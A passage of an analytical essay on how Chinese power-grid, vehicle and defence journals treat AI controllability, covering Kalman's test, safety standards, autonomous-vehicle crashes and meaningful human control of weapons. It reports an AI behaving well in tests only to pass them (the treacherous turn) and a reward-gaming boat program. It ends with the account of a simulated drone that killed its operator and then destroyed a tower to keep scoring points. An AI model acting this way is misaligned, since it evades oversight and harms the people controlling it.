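Neither of their main foreign sources supports this. Bostrom defines superintelligence by what it can do and deliberately leaves open whether it would have experiences. Tegmark lists the fear of AI "turning conscious" among popular myths, since the real worry is a competent machine whose goals differ from ours. The connection may have come from the term 强人工智能 ("strong AI"). The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a suitably programmed computer really has a mind, and the Chinese term has kept some of that meaning. Zeng and Sun's survey defined strong AI without mentioning consciousness, but some participants still argued that strong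 AI was impossible because machines could never be conscious.

The article's connection between consciousness and danger is flawed. Anyone who doubts that machines can be conscious can dismiss the whole danger, and the authors admit that the question is unanswered. Engineers also couldn't use consciousness as a warning sign, because there is no accepted test for it. The connection doesn't even fit the article's best example, because a machine could stimulate people's facial muscles without being aware of anything. Worse, the authors recommend research that would help AGI "develop consciousness similar to that of human beings", which on their own account would create one of the three sources of danger.

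The Substack essay suggests a more generous reading of them. In the passages on danger, "consciousness" would cover something like a machine's awareness of its situation and its ability to scheme, and in the recommendation it would mean the mental structure that lets people learn from a few examples. They may well have meant this, and it would remove the contradiction. But they also ask whether the law should treat a conscious AGI as property, which makes most sense if they mean consciousness literally.

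The argument would be stronger if it did not mention consciousness, because self-improvement, the unreliability of early tests and the difficulty of stating a goal are also reasons to worry about an unconscious machine. Wang had recognized this in 2020, requiring only that "strong AI 2" be able to change its goals.

### The English translation and its foreign readers

Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse, the founding director of the organisation now called Concordia AI, contributed to an English translation that the journal put on its website. The translators chose to write "security" for 安全 (anquan) throughout, rather than decide between "safety" and "security" case by case. As a result, some passages about accidents sound as if they were about attackers.

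Concordia also organised lectures on AI alignment for Chinese audiences, with speakers such as Tegmark, and translated English works on the subject into Chinese. In February 2022 one of its analysts told a conference that the article was a sign of growing Chinese interest in AI safety. The analyst also said that the article was based on Bostrom's book, and that many Chinese safety researchers preferred topics such as robustness over the question of how to specify a machine's goals.

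Later readers mostly quoted one sentence from the conclusion, which states that if an intelligence explosion occurs, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Wasil and Durgin put this first among their Chinese statements on extreme risk and credited it to scientists at Peking University. They didn't mention Bostrom or quote the next sentence, in which the article's authors call for countermeasures to avoid that result. Wasil and Durgin acknowledge that their search was not systematic and that they looked for statements recognising extreme risks. They also used existing English translations where they could, so Concordia's work probably made this article easier to find and quote than others.

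Sheehan (2024), in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, presented the article as an early sign of concern among China's leading scientists and kept the condition about countermeasures. Sheehan noted that its arguments were "not especially novel" and that it mattered because Gao sat on high-level government advisory bodies. That is a fair reason to take notice, though Sheehan calls the article "Gao's paper" and Gao was the last of its seven authors. At a Shanghai conference in July 2024, Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while other senior Chinese scientists called for urgent work on safety.

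The sentence is very close to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom asks in one chapter whether doom is the default outcome, and opens the next by asking whether people could arrange a "controlled detonation", with initial conditions that lead to a broadly acceptable result. Liu and colleagues likewise follow their warning with a call for a "controlled intelligence explosion" with proper initial foundations and acceptable consequences. The main difference is that Bostrom called catastrophe a *plausible* default outcome, while Liu and colleagues used the word "inevitably".

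Liu and colleagues had restated a Western argument in Chinese, and it was then put back into English and used as evidence of what Chinese scientists thought. The article does show that these seven found Bostrom convincing enough to repeat in their own name. They were also writing in Chinese for a domestic journal, so they were probably not trying to impress foreigners. But they did not reach Bostrom's conclusion independently, so treating his warning and theirs as separate would count the same argument twice.

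Foreign readers also tended to overlook the authors' complaint about a lack of concern in China. In their introduction, they write that Chinese researchers and companies pay more attention to developing AI than to the security of AGI, and that the country is behind the international frontier on the subject.

Better evidence has appeared since then. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection of statements compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, omits the article and quotes senior officials and well-known scientists instead. Huang, for one, kept returning to the subject. According to the Substack essay, he signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, but later preferred to speed up defences, arguing that one should strengthen the shield rather than blunt the spear. BAAI has nevertheless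 produced little safety research.

### Chinese readers

The article's readership in China is harder to trace. The journal's website records 5,784 visits and no citations. The citation count may be too low, since such counters often miss citations in other Chinese journals, and some of the visits were by foreigners who came for the translation. Still, there is no sign that engineers in power, vehicles or defence took up the article, and its best-documented readers are foreign analysts.

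Engineers may have had little reason to cite the article. Someone designing a protection system for a substation needs to know what to measure, what limit to set and what should happen when a measurement exceeds it. The article calls for clear and executable standards but doesn't propose any.

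## Power-grid and vehicle journals: controllability as an engineering property

Power and vehicle engineers had their own quantitative definitions of control long before their journals began to cover AI. 可控性 (kekongxing, "controllability") could mean a mathematical property of a system or a driver's chance of avoiding harm. Most engineers kept these meanings when they wrote about AI, so the word often appears in articles that are not about people being unable to stop an AI system.

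### Kalman's test

The mathematical definition comes from Rudolf Kalman, a Hungarian-American engineer who published it around 1960. Kalman described a system by its state, a list of numbers such as position and speed. In the simplest case the state x changes according to

ẋ = Ax + Bu

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state, A describes how the system moves when nobody interferes, u is the input and B describes what the input acts on. The system is controllable if some input can drive it from any state to any other in a finite time.

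Engineers don't have to try every pair of states. If the state has n numbers, they write out the matrix

[B, AB, A²B, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B]

and find its rank, which counts the columns that aren't combinations of the others. The system is controllable exactly when the rank is n.

Suppose the state consists of position and speed, and A = [[0, 1], [0, 0]]. Speed is the rate at which position changes, and it stays constant unless something acts on it. If B = [0, 1]ᵀ, the input changes the speed, as a car's pedals do. Then AB = [1, 0]ᵀ, and the controllability matrix [B AB] is [[0, 1], [1, 0]]. Its rank is 2, so the system is controllable.

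If B = [1, 0]ᵀ, the input changes the position directly but does not affect the speed. Then AB = [0, 0]ᵀ and the matrix is [[1, 0], [0, 0]], which has rank 1, so the system is not controllable. Someone on a moving airport walkway is in this situation. They can reach any point along it by walking forwards or backwards, but they cannot change the belt's speed.

A system that passes Kalman's controllability test can be steered to any state, including an unsafe one. The test also sets no limit on the size of the input, but real brakes have limited force. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared needs 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If a wall is 20 metres ahead, the car will hit it, even though its equations are controllable. The test result is the same whether the input comes from a driver, a neural network or a hacker, so controllability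 in Kalman's sense doesn't depend on who is in charge.

Control engineers use other tools to keep a system out of danger. *Real-time Safety Assessment Techniques of Dynamic Systems* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025), published in *Acta Automatica Sinica*, reviews many of them. Its definitions come from Chinese military standards, in which 安全性 (anquanxing, "safety") is the ability to avoid casualties, damage and harm to health or the environment, while reliability is the ability to do a job for a set time without breaking down. By these definitions, a drone that flies into a power line while working perfectly is reliable but not safe.

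One such tool is the barrier function, which marks the boundary of the safe states. A controller may choose any input that keeps the system inside that boundary. For the car, the boundary is the stopping distance, and the controller must brake by the time the car reaches it. The 2021 Peking University paper on monitoring an AGI had no such boundary, because it would first have had to define reasonable behaviour.

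### Uncontrollable wind

Power-grid operators must keep supply and demand equal from moment to moment, and grid engineers mostly use 可控 (controllable) for things that help operators do this. Wang Jiye (2022), in *Application and Prospect of Source-grid-load-storage Coordination Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts coal-fired power stations, whose output people can set, with wind and solar power, whose output is only weakly controllable (弱可控). Wang works at the research institute of State Grid, the state company that runs most of China's grid and paid for the study, so the article is about as close to the operators' own view as journal articles get.

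Wang saw AI as a way to regain control. Better forecasts of wind, sunshine and demand would help make the system 可观可控, "observable and controllable". Kalman defined both properties, and a system is observable if engineers can work out its state from what they measure. Wang also wrote of "uncontrollable" (不可控) changes in supply and demand, which Jiang's classifier could easily have counted as concern about uncontrollable AI.

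AlphaGo has a very different role here. Many social scientists had linked it to fears about human agency, but Wang's reference list includes Wang's own 2018 report about building an "AlphaGo" for the grid.

### What grid engineers found wrong with AI

Wang Jiye was less enthusiastic about existing AI. Wang writes that, apart from some well-tested uses in language and image recognition, AI functions meant to make decisions all depart from expectations or break constraints to some degree. This is close to Wang Yanyu's 2020 definition of loss of control as a system's departure from its original goal. But Wang Jiye never uses the word 失控 (shikong, "loss of control"), and treats the behaviour as a reason the technology isn't ready to install.

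Another review from the same month, *Review on Stability Assessment and Decision for Power Systems* (杨博 et al., 2022), covers the obstacles in more detail. It cites 197 works on using AI to judge whether a grid will stay stable after a disturbance and to choose a response. Engineers typically train such a model on simulated faults, then apply it to live measurements and correct it as results come in.

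A power grid can hardly tolerate a model's errors, because a missed warning could lead to a collapse that affects the whole economy. Conditions on the grid can also differ from the training data, since maintenance and switching keep changing the grid's layout and most researchers train models on common faults, leaving out rare combinations. Real faults are scarce in the data because a grid works normally nearly all the time. Operators distrust a model that predicts instability without explaining why. 杨博 and colleagues write that a lack of explanation also means "danger", because nobody can tell where the model went wrong.

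Their remedies are practical. Engineers can simulate the missing faults and update a model gradually when the grid's layout changes. They can fit a simpler model around a single decision to see which measurements influenced it. People and AI can check each other's decisions. Engineers can also run several models side by side and treat the grid as unstable if any one of them predicts instability.

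That last rule catches more real dangers but produces more false alarms. If five models each raise a false alarm in 2 percent of cases, independently of one another, at least one will do so in about 10 percent of cases (1 − 0.98⁵). On a grid, a false alarm can disconnect power stations or customers. 杨博 and colleagues noticed part of this problem, pointing out that nobody had studied who would be responsible if a mistaken assessment set off emergency controls.

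*Smart grid dispatch powered by deep learning* (Huang, Wu and Guo, 2022) reviews a more routine task, which is deciding every few minutes how much each power station should produce to meet demand within the grid's limits. Its reference list includes research on fooling neural networks with small changes to the input, and on whether machine learning in power systems is vulnerable to this. It also includes work on formal verification, proving that a neural network's output will stay within limits for every input in a given range. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of successful tests, but it covers only the range the engineers chose.

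None of the three reviews draws on alignment research or describes an accident that AI caused. The accidents 杨博 and colleagues mention are blackouts. They took their definition of new-generation AI from a Chinese defence journal and their list of its main branches from the State Council's 2017 plan. Wang Jiye's references are more international and include the OpenAI paper that introduced GPT-3, DeepMind's work on controlling a fusion reactor and a survey of trustworthy AI. Wang had evidently read research from laboratories that also worked on alignment, but drew on it mainly for what AI could do.

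### Rewards and constraints

Wang did encounter one of the central problems of alignment. Reinforcement learning uses rewards to train a program, so engineers who want the program to run a grid have to express good operation as a score. Wang warns that a badly constructed reward can ruin the training. For example, if the program is rewarded or penalized at every step for how well it balances supply and demand, it learns faster, but its long-term score no longer has a clear physical meaning.

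OpenAI's boat-racing program had shown what can go wrong when a score poorly matches the task. Wang was concerned that the method would be hard to extend to other problems, but didn't consider that a program might find a harmful way to score well.

The remedy Wang prefers is "safe reinforcement learning", which separates the reward from the limits. A common version is to

maximise E[Σ γᵗrₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d

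where r is the reward at each step t, c is a penalty for breaking a limit, such as a safe voltage, γ gives later steps less weight, E is the average over what might happen and d is the total penalty that engineers will accept. The program can't make up for dangerous voltages by saving money. But the limit applies to an average, so a rare and serious violation may still fit within it. Wang claims only that such methods keep decisions within bounds "to a certain extent", which seems right.

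Someone still has to choose the goal. In an emergency, a grid may have to cut off some customers to save the rest, and 杨博 and colleagues describe programs that aim to cut as little power as possible. A hospital uses less power than a large factory, so it counts for less toward that goal. Grid companies can give hospitals priority, but engineers have to write that priority into the program. This is a grid engineering example of how difficult it is to specify what people want, which the review doesn't discuss.

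### A human in the loop, if there is time

Wang writes that people have the final say over AI's decisions and should supervise it in uncertain situations, an arrangement Wang calls 人在回路 ("human in the loop"). The idea seems to have reached grid engineers from inside China. Wang links it to "hybrid-augmented intelligence", a research theme in the 2017 plan that combines human and machine abilities, and cites a 2017 article on it by Zheng Nanning and colleagues. *Knowledge Evolution Technology Based on Hybrid-augmented Intelligence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2022) offered the same combination as a way to make AI more usable in dispatch, and usefulness was at least as strong a motive as safety.

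Human supervision also depends on the time available. In Wang's scheme, coordination across the grid takes minutes, responses take seconds and direct control takes milliseconds. An operator can review the plan for the next hour but can't approve a command that must take effect within milliseconds. Protective relays have worked without human approval for decades, and engineers accept this because a relay follows a simple rule that they set and tested beforehand. Replacing the relay with a neural network would need a different justification.

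Wang expects AI on the grid to move from assisting decisions to coordination and then to "autonomous control" (自主控制), but doesn't explain how people would still make the final decisions at that stage.

### Alignment with the laws of physics

Four years later, the same journal published a paper that uses the vocabulary of alignment. *Key Scientific Issues, Challenges and Prospects of Power System Foundation Models* (Du, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) discusses large models that engineers could adapt to many tasks. Some would be language models, such as DeepSeek or ChatGPT, with added knowledge of the grid, while others would learn from grid data alone.

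They use 对齐 (duiqi, "alignment") in more than one way. Sometimes it means matching different kinds of data, so that a satellite picture of a storm and the drop in solar output it causes count as the same event. Elsewhere it means making a model's output physically possible and economical. For this they recommend reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model towards answers that people prefer, and a related method called direct preference optimisation. AI companies had made RLHF well known as a way to align chatbots, so they are clearly borrowing from that work here.

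The idea changed in the process. Du and colleagues suggest that the feedback could come from a grid simulator or measures of safe operation, as well as from experts' preferences. Checking in a simulator whether a plan obeys the power-flow equations is much easier than checking whether a chatbot's answer is good, but a simulator can't be used to decide how much extra people should pay for a lower risk of blackouts.

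This review also applies 可控性 to something new, the large model itself. Du and colleagues write of making the model more trustworthy and controllable, citing a survey on the safety of language models. They also cite *Safe RLHF*, in which researchers at Peking University scored helpfulness and harm separately, to support human-in-the-loop cooperation, though that isn't the paper's main subject.

Du and colleagues' most useful proposal is to have a language model check, before anyone carries out an operation, whether it needs permission from the dispatch centre and whether the grid could still run after losing any single component. This would catch a program that exceeds its authority, but the model could invent a rule or overlook one. They know that language models make things up, and want the model to show its sources and assumptions. Conventional software seems safer for calculations such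 as the effect of losing a component, and elsewhere they do want models to use it.

### Controllability in a car

In vehicle journals, 可控性 (controllability) concerns how people react to a fault. The international standard ISO 26262 and China's version, GB/T 34590, issued in 2017, cover functional safety, which concerns harm from faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. Under both, engineers rate a hypothetical fault in a particular situation, such as the brakes engaging by themselves on a motorway, in three respects. Severity is how badly people could be hurt, exposure is how often the car is in that situation, and controllability is how likely the driver or others involved are to avoid the harm by reacting in time.

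The controllability scale runs from C0, for situations that people can generally control, to C3. As a guide, a situation is C1 if at least 99 percent of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 if 90 to 99 percent could, and C3 if fewer than 90 percent could. Together the three ratings determine the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), which runs from A to D, with stricter design and testing requirements at higher levels.

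If severity and exposure stay at their highest values, S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries) and E4 (a very common situation), controllability alone changes the result:

| Controllability | Drivers who could avoid the harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 99 percent or more | ASIL B |
| C2 | 90 to 99 percent | ASIL C |
| C3 | Fewer than 90 percent | ASIL D |

The scale measures what people can do after the machine goes wrong, so it is much closer than Kalman's test to the everyday idea of keeping AI under human control. It also means that manufacturers must do more in advance when a driver can do less.

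Automation pushes cars towards the bottom row. In *Current Status and Future Outlook of System Functional Safety Mechanisms* (2024), Luo, Liu and colleagues, all engineers at the carmaker BYD, report that most safety goals now belong in level D, especially those for electronic braking and steering. If the steering wheel has no mechanical connection to the wheels, a driver can't make up for an electronic failure by turning it harder. The article therefore concentrates on backup systems and ways to keep a car running, with reduced abilities, after something breaks.

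唐, 李 and 张 (2021), in *自动驾驶故障安全运动规划方法综述*, surveyed a related task, planning a safe path for a self-driving car that has lost part of its ability to sense its surroundings, make decisions or steer. The car has to keep its passengers safe using whatever still works, without relying on a driver.

### Harm without a fault

Functional safety doesn't cover dangerous behaviour by a car whose parts are all working. For example, a working camera may fail to recognise an overturned lorry. Engineers call safety from such hazards "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, and in Chinese 预期功能安全 (yuqi gongneng anquan). Here 安全 clearly means safety rather than security, since a different standard covers attacks.

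The idea reached Chinese engineers largely through the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which published a preliminary specification in 2019 and the full standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in 2022. China's version, GB/T 43267, followed in 2023. This route is much easier to trace than any in the general articles on AI risk, because Chinese authors cite the standard by number and use its definitions.

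Wang Hong, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on an Emerging Safety Challenge for Autonomous Vehicles*, introduced the subject to readers of *Engineering*, a Chinese Academy of Engineering journal. In the Chinese version, they follow ISO 21448 in defining the problem as unreasonable risk from shortcomings in a system's intended function or its implementation. They attribute it to the complexity of the cars, the endless variety of traffic, and uncertain, opaque AI algorithms, problems much like those grid engineers had complained of.

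ISO divides driving situations into four areas, according to whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Engineers try to shrink the two hazardous areas. They can redesign the car for a known hazard or keep it from driving in conditions where the hazard arises. They have to search for unknown hazards through simulation and long test drives, and they can never show that none are left.

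Luo and colleagues want to bring ISO 21448 into ISO 26262, so that engineers deal with faults and shortcomings together. Two years later, *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA* (Zhong, Fang and colleagues, 2026), by another BYD team, used both standards. STPA, developed by the American engineer Nancy Leveson, treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts ask what would happen if a command never came, came when it shouldn't, came at the wrong time or lasted too long. This can uncover dangers even when every part works as designed. It can also show how one faulty part leads to a dangerous command, as when a false sensor reading made the Boeing 737 MAX push its nose down repeatedly.

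### The Tesla and Uber crashes

Two fatal American crashes show why engineers needed the second standard. On 7 May 2016 a Tesla Model S using Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance but relies on the driver to supervise, drove under a lorry turning across a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. Federal regulators found no defect in the car. They noted that its automatic braking was designed mainly to prevent rear-end collisions, and that the lorry should have been visible to the driver for at least seven seconds.

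The NTSB, America's transport accident investigator, reached a broader conclusion in 2017. It blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and the Tesla driver for inattention caused by relying too much on automation. It also found that Tesla's design had contributed by letting the driver disengage from driving for long periods. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected hands on the wheel for only about 25 seconds of that time.

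Almost any attentive driver could have braked within seven seconds, which would suggest a good controllability rating. But after a system has worked well for half an hour, its driver has little reason to keep paying attention. Anyone who assumes an alert driver when rating controllability will therefore overestimate it in the very cars that need the least from the driver. ISO 21448 partly addresses this by requiring engineers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse.

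On 18 March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's 2019 report, the car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier movements, so it couldn't predict her path. Uber's engineers hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

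The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second in such cases to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking while the car drove itself. The safety operator, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at a phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

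The car was going about 70 kilometres an hour when it first detected Herzberg. With the same brakes as in the earlier example, it needed about 24 metres to stop and had more than 100. The car was controllable in Kalman's sense and its hardware hadn't failed, but its software followed a design that was wrong.

Wang Yanyu had used these crashes more loosely in 2020, classing both as 失效 ("failure"), meaning a wrong decision by a system doing its set job. That description fits the Uber car quite well. But vehicle engineers normally use 失效 for a part or system that can no longer do what it should, and the investigators' findings rule out that explanation. The category also doesn't obviously cover the distracted people or Uber's decision to delay the brakes.

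The engineering literature connects the crashes with the standards. *A Study on Functional Safety, SOTIF and RSS*, a 2021 paper from the engineering society SAE, cites both crashes as setbacks for the promise of safer driving, then examines how well the standards handle the relationship between people and automation. This approach would give an engineer a list of things to change in the car, rather than the category of risk a reader would take from Wang Yanyu.

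China had its own fatal Tesla crash before the one in Florida. In January 2016, a 23-year-old died in Hebei when a Tesla ran into a road-sweeping vehicle. Tesla at first said the damage made it impossible to tell whether Autopilot had been on, and much of what the public later learned came from the family's lawsuit. For the American crashes, anyone could download a report with timings to a tenth of a second. This difference in available detail may be one innocent reason authors chose foreign cases.

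### Did these journals leave alignment out?

The grid reviews of 2022 contain nothing about machines that resist correction or seek power, the risks a reader of Bostrom would look for. The vehicle articles are about braking, sensors and backup systems. These omissions don't necessarily mean that the concern about controlling AI lost its most important part when industry took it up.

That would require the concern to have reached these authors, and there is little sign that it did before 2022. More likely, they met a related problem and used the tools they had. They were cautious because of the risk of blackouts and crashes. Even without Bostrom's work, grid engineers would have needed to know what a neural network does when three lines fail at once, and carmakers would have needed ISO 21448.

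This work overlaps considerably with alignment research. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* had described a robot that applies in a factory what it learned in an office, and a model that meets an unfamiliar grid layout poses the same problem. Safe reinforcement learning addresses another of the paper's examples, a robot that tries a wet mop on an electrical socket. An operator who can't check a model's reasoning in time faces a version of the paper's oversight problem. Grid engineers worked on all of these problems without using the paper's terms, and often with more exact limits and measurements than it offered.

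Wang Jiye's reading list is the best evidence for the opposing view, because it shows that foreign AI research was reaching grid engineers and that they chose from it. The choice is clearer by 2026, when Du and colleagues adopted the name and methods of alignment for a narrower purpose. They arguably left out the broader purpose, though a review about running a grid had limited reason to include it.

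Their omission does matter if AI on the grid becomes as capable and independent as they hope. Kalman's theory starts from equations that engineers know and an input that someone has already chosen. It doesn't help anyone choose a goal, and its equations don't change in response to attempts to control the system. A barrier function protects only the boundary that engineers thought to draw. ISO 26262 deals with departures from a given description of what the car should do. ISO 21448 also covers whether the design itself is good enough, but engineers still have to recognise harm, in situations they can describe or at least sample.

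All of these methods also rely on tests. A car that brakes for a dummy on a test track will normally brake for a similar dummy elsewhere, because its braking doesn't depend on whether it is being tested. Bostrom's treacherous turn describes a machine that behaves well in tests in order to pass them. Neither Kalman's test nor an ASIL can reveal such a machine, and more test driving wouldn't help if it could tell a test from a real road. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 specification on the controllability of AI systems, does apply the term "controllability" to the AI itself. In today's cars and grid software, an unfamiliar fault or a distracted driver is still more likely to cause an accident than a machine of this kind, so the engineers had good reason to start with those risks.

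## Defence journals: keeping commanders in control of AI weapons

Armed forces want a weapon that attacks the targets its commander would have chosen and nothing else. Weapons designers can't define safety as the absence of harm, as carmakers can, because weapons are usually meant to do harm. Chinese defence authors therefore write a good deal about whether commanders can trust AI and who decides to use force.

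For *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of CSET, the Georgetown research centre, read 130 articles on military AI that appeared in CNKI between 2020 and 2022, then concentrated on 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it.

### What the authors complained about

Members of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) and its academies wrote 20 of the 59 articles, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 were by people who gave no affiliation or worked elsewhere. More than three-quarters of the articles came out in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other state bodies. Of these journals, 国防科技 (National Defense Technology) published the most, with nine.

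Like the grid engineers, many of these authors complained that AI models are opaque, easy to fool and unreliable in unfamiliar conditions. The PLA is also short of data. Authors from a naval academy reported that some military records exist only on paper. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and exercises are milder than combat. Even data from a real battle might be hard to label correctly, because the enemy will have tried to deceive the sensors, a problem with no equivalent on a power grid.

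Authors wrote that autonomous weapons are also hard to test because engineers can't try them in every possible situation, some tests are dangerous, and China lacked standards for evaluating them.

Bresnick reports that most of the cited authors thought the new technologies could upset the balance between nuclear powers. The search made this result likely because it favoured authors who write about that balance, pairing AI or machine learning with "deterrence", "nuclear weapons" or "strategic stability", and AI with "weapon". Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness, since open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, but an engineer who recommends research on better sensors may just want funding for it.

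### Where loss of control comes in

Bresnick's table of worries about trustworthiness has 20 entries, of which eight are about explainability and only two about controllability. For those two, Bresnick cites one article on crimes involving AI weapons and another on the laws of war, neither from a defence journal. In the main text, Bresnick adds an article from 外交评论 (Foreign Affairs Review). PLA-affiliated authors in that journal also discussed a 2011 cyberattack on the American base in Nevada that operated Predator and Reaper drones. An intruder who takes over a drone threatens its owner's control, but this is a different problem from a drone failing to follow its operator's commands.

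CSET's *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict?*, which draws on the same survey, reports fears that war itself could escalate in a "rapid, uncontrollable" way. Two countries' systems could each work as designed and still respond to each other faster than either government could decide what it wanted, much as the selling programs did in the flash crash.

Jia Zifang and Wang Dong were less worried than some others in the survey. In *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (2020), they argued that AI makes fighting units more capable, unmanned units cheaper and decisions faster, and lets forces operate as decentralised networks. They concluded that these changes strengthen the great powers' conventional deterrence without disturbing nuclear stability. Bresnick cites them on AI's limits and on the speed and confusion of future combat, so readers of the survey could easily take them for pessimists.

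Their optimism depends partly on describing AI as a tool that processes data by explicit rules. The arithmetic inside a neural network does follow explicit rules, but nobody wrote a rule for telling a tank from a tractor, which is the decision a commander has to trust.

### Approving, supervising and setting limits

People debating autonomous weapons usually say that commanders should keep "meaningful human control", a phrase the British organisation Article 36 popularised from 2013. Governments have never agreed on a definition, but most versions require a person who understands the weapon and the target, has time to judge the attack and can be held responsible for it. The word "meaningful" is meant to exclude control by someone who presses a button without meeting these conditions.

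There are three common arrangements. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack. With a human "on the loop", the weapon attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human "out of the loop", it acts alone once launched, though a commander may have limited the area, time and kinds of target beforehand.

Suppose a ship detects missiles 20 kilometres away, flying at 300 metres per second, so that they will arrive in about 67 seconds. An officer facing one missile can look at the evidence before approving a shot, but with 20 the officer has about three seconds for each and will probably approve whatever the computer suggests. A supervisor would be no more likely to spot an airliner among them. A commander who sets limits beforehand has time to think, but has to foresee that an airliner might be there.

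Approval can fail even with a single target. In 2003, during the Iraq war, the crew of an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that their system had misclassified as a missile, killing both airmen.

Chinese statements about keeping commanders in control often leave open how much a weapon may do on its own. The Star's *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025) describes an article in PLA Daily, the PLA's newspaper, that favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". That phrase describes a weapon with limits set in advance at least as well as one that waits for approval. CNA, an American research organisation, found in *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare* (2021) that most Chinese authors wanted people to stay in command, especially of strategy, but with only limited control over machines in tactical fighting, so an author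 can insist on human command and still accept a drone that picks its own targets.

### From Geneva into Chinese

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Chinese authors could follow the talks without English, since the International Committee of the Red Cross (2016) issued its views for the April 2016 meeting in Chinese. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The definition covers some weapons already in use, which the Red Cross considered an advantage because people could study how those weapons worked.

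These concerns also spread through American books. In *自主武器如何变革未来战争* (2020), Zhu Qichao and Long Kun of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology reviewed *Army of None* by Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who had helped write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. They presented the book's central question as whether to hand life-and-death decisions to machines, and called the book a useful reference, though they considered the author's standpoint limited. Long later co-wrote an article on the risks of military AI, one of those in Bresnick's survey.

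By 2022 two articles in the survey had 有意义的人类控制 in their titles. The phrase is a word-for-word translation of "meaningful human control", so it was almost certainly borrowed, though a footnote would be needed to confirm it. Leng Xinyu's article appeared in an international law journal, and Wang Meili and Du Chenjie's in a university humanities journal. Leng had also written about arms control for the defence journal 国防科技 in 2021, so defence readers had met the lawyers' debate.

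Some Chinese scholars saw the phrase "human control" as part of a political contest. Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao and Su (2023), in *致命性自主武器全球治理中“人类控制”的联盟政治*, described rival coalitions in Geneva, one of developed countries led by the United States and another of 13 developing countries. The Americans preferred "human judgement", which a commander can exercise before launch without being able to stop the weapon afterwards, whereas "control" suggests that somebody still can. In a later report, Zhu Rongsheng and Su (2023) complained that Western countries were using voluntary rules on military AI to increase their own advantage.

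### What China would ban

China's official position on these weapons looks stricter than it is. In 2016, according to a machine-made summary of China's *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016), it supported a binding protocol. Then in July 2022 China (2022) submitted a working paper that separated "unacceptable" autonomous weapons from "acceptable" ones. A glossary from CISS, Tsinghua University's centre for international security, lists five basic features of the unacceptable kind:

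- it is lethal
- nobody intervenes or controls it at any point in its mission
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills regardless of conditions, place or target
- it learns from its surroundings and develops abilities beyond what people expected

A weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, so a drone that hunted and killed people by itself would fall outside it if it had a working off switch. The drone wouldn't clearly be acceptable either, because acceptable weapons must always remain under human control, allow humans to suspend them at any time and be able to follow the laws of war. The paper leaves a wide gap between the two categories, and many weapons that armies want to build could fall into it.

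The last feature is close to Wang Yanyu's 2020 definition of loss of control, which also required a machine that learns and then behaves unexpectedly. Hardly any general would want a machine with all of these features, so China would give up little by banning it. Campaigners for meaningful human control want a person to understand and answer for attacks even by much simpler weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) points out that drones and targeting systems with significant autonomous functions have already appeared in recent conflicts.

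Later Chinese papers are broader and vaguer. *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, which China submitted to the UN in 2025, says that humans bear final responsibility and that people must control the relevant weapons. It repeats the formula 安全、可靠、可控 ("safe, reliable and controllable") from the State Council's 2017 plan. It also says that major powers should not use AI to seek absolute military superiority, a statement plainly aimed at the United States.

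### Project Maven and the drone that never flew

Chinese authors have drawn different lessons from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to label objects in drone footage, with Google among the early contractors. Wang Yanyu used it in 2020 to argue that a company's ethics code means little. Liu Yang's *美军“转正”美科技公司AI系统,专家解读* (2026), in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, treats it as a sign of American progress. Liu reports that the software company Palantir won a $480 million contract in 2024, and that the Pentagon raised the ceiling to $1.3 billion in 2025 and then decided to make Maven a permanent programme.

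Liu credits Palantir with the project from the start, which excludes Google's early role. A Beijing academic whom Liu interviewed described today's Maven as a command platform that combines data from satellites, drones and radar and picks out possible targets. Neither version of Maven involves a machine that has escaped human control, but an officer who relies on today's version may have less control than one who looks at labelled photographs. An author who cites "Maven" therefore needs to say which version they mean.

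The drone story seems to be the example that Wang had lacked. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, who headed AI testing for the US Air Force, told a conference in London about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying air defences. Its operator sometimes forbade an attack, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communications tower that carried the operator's orders.

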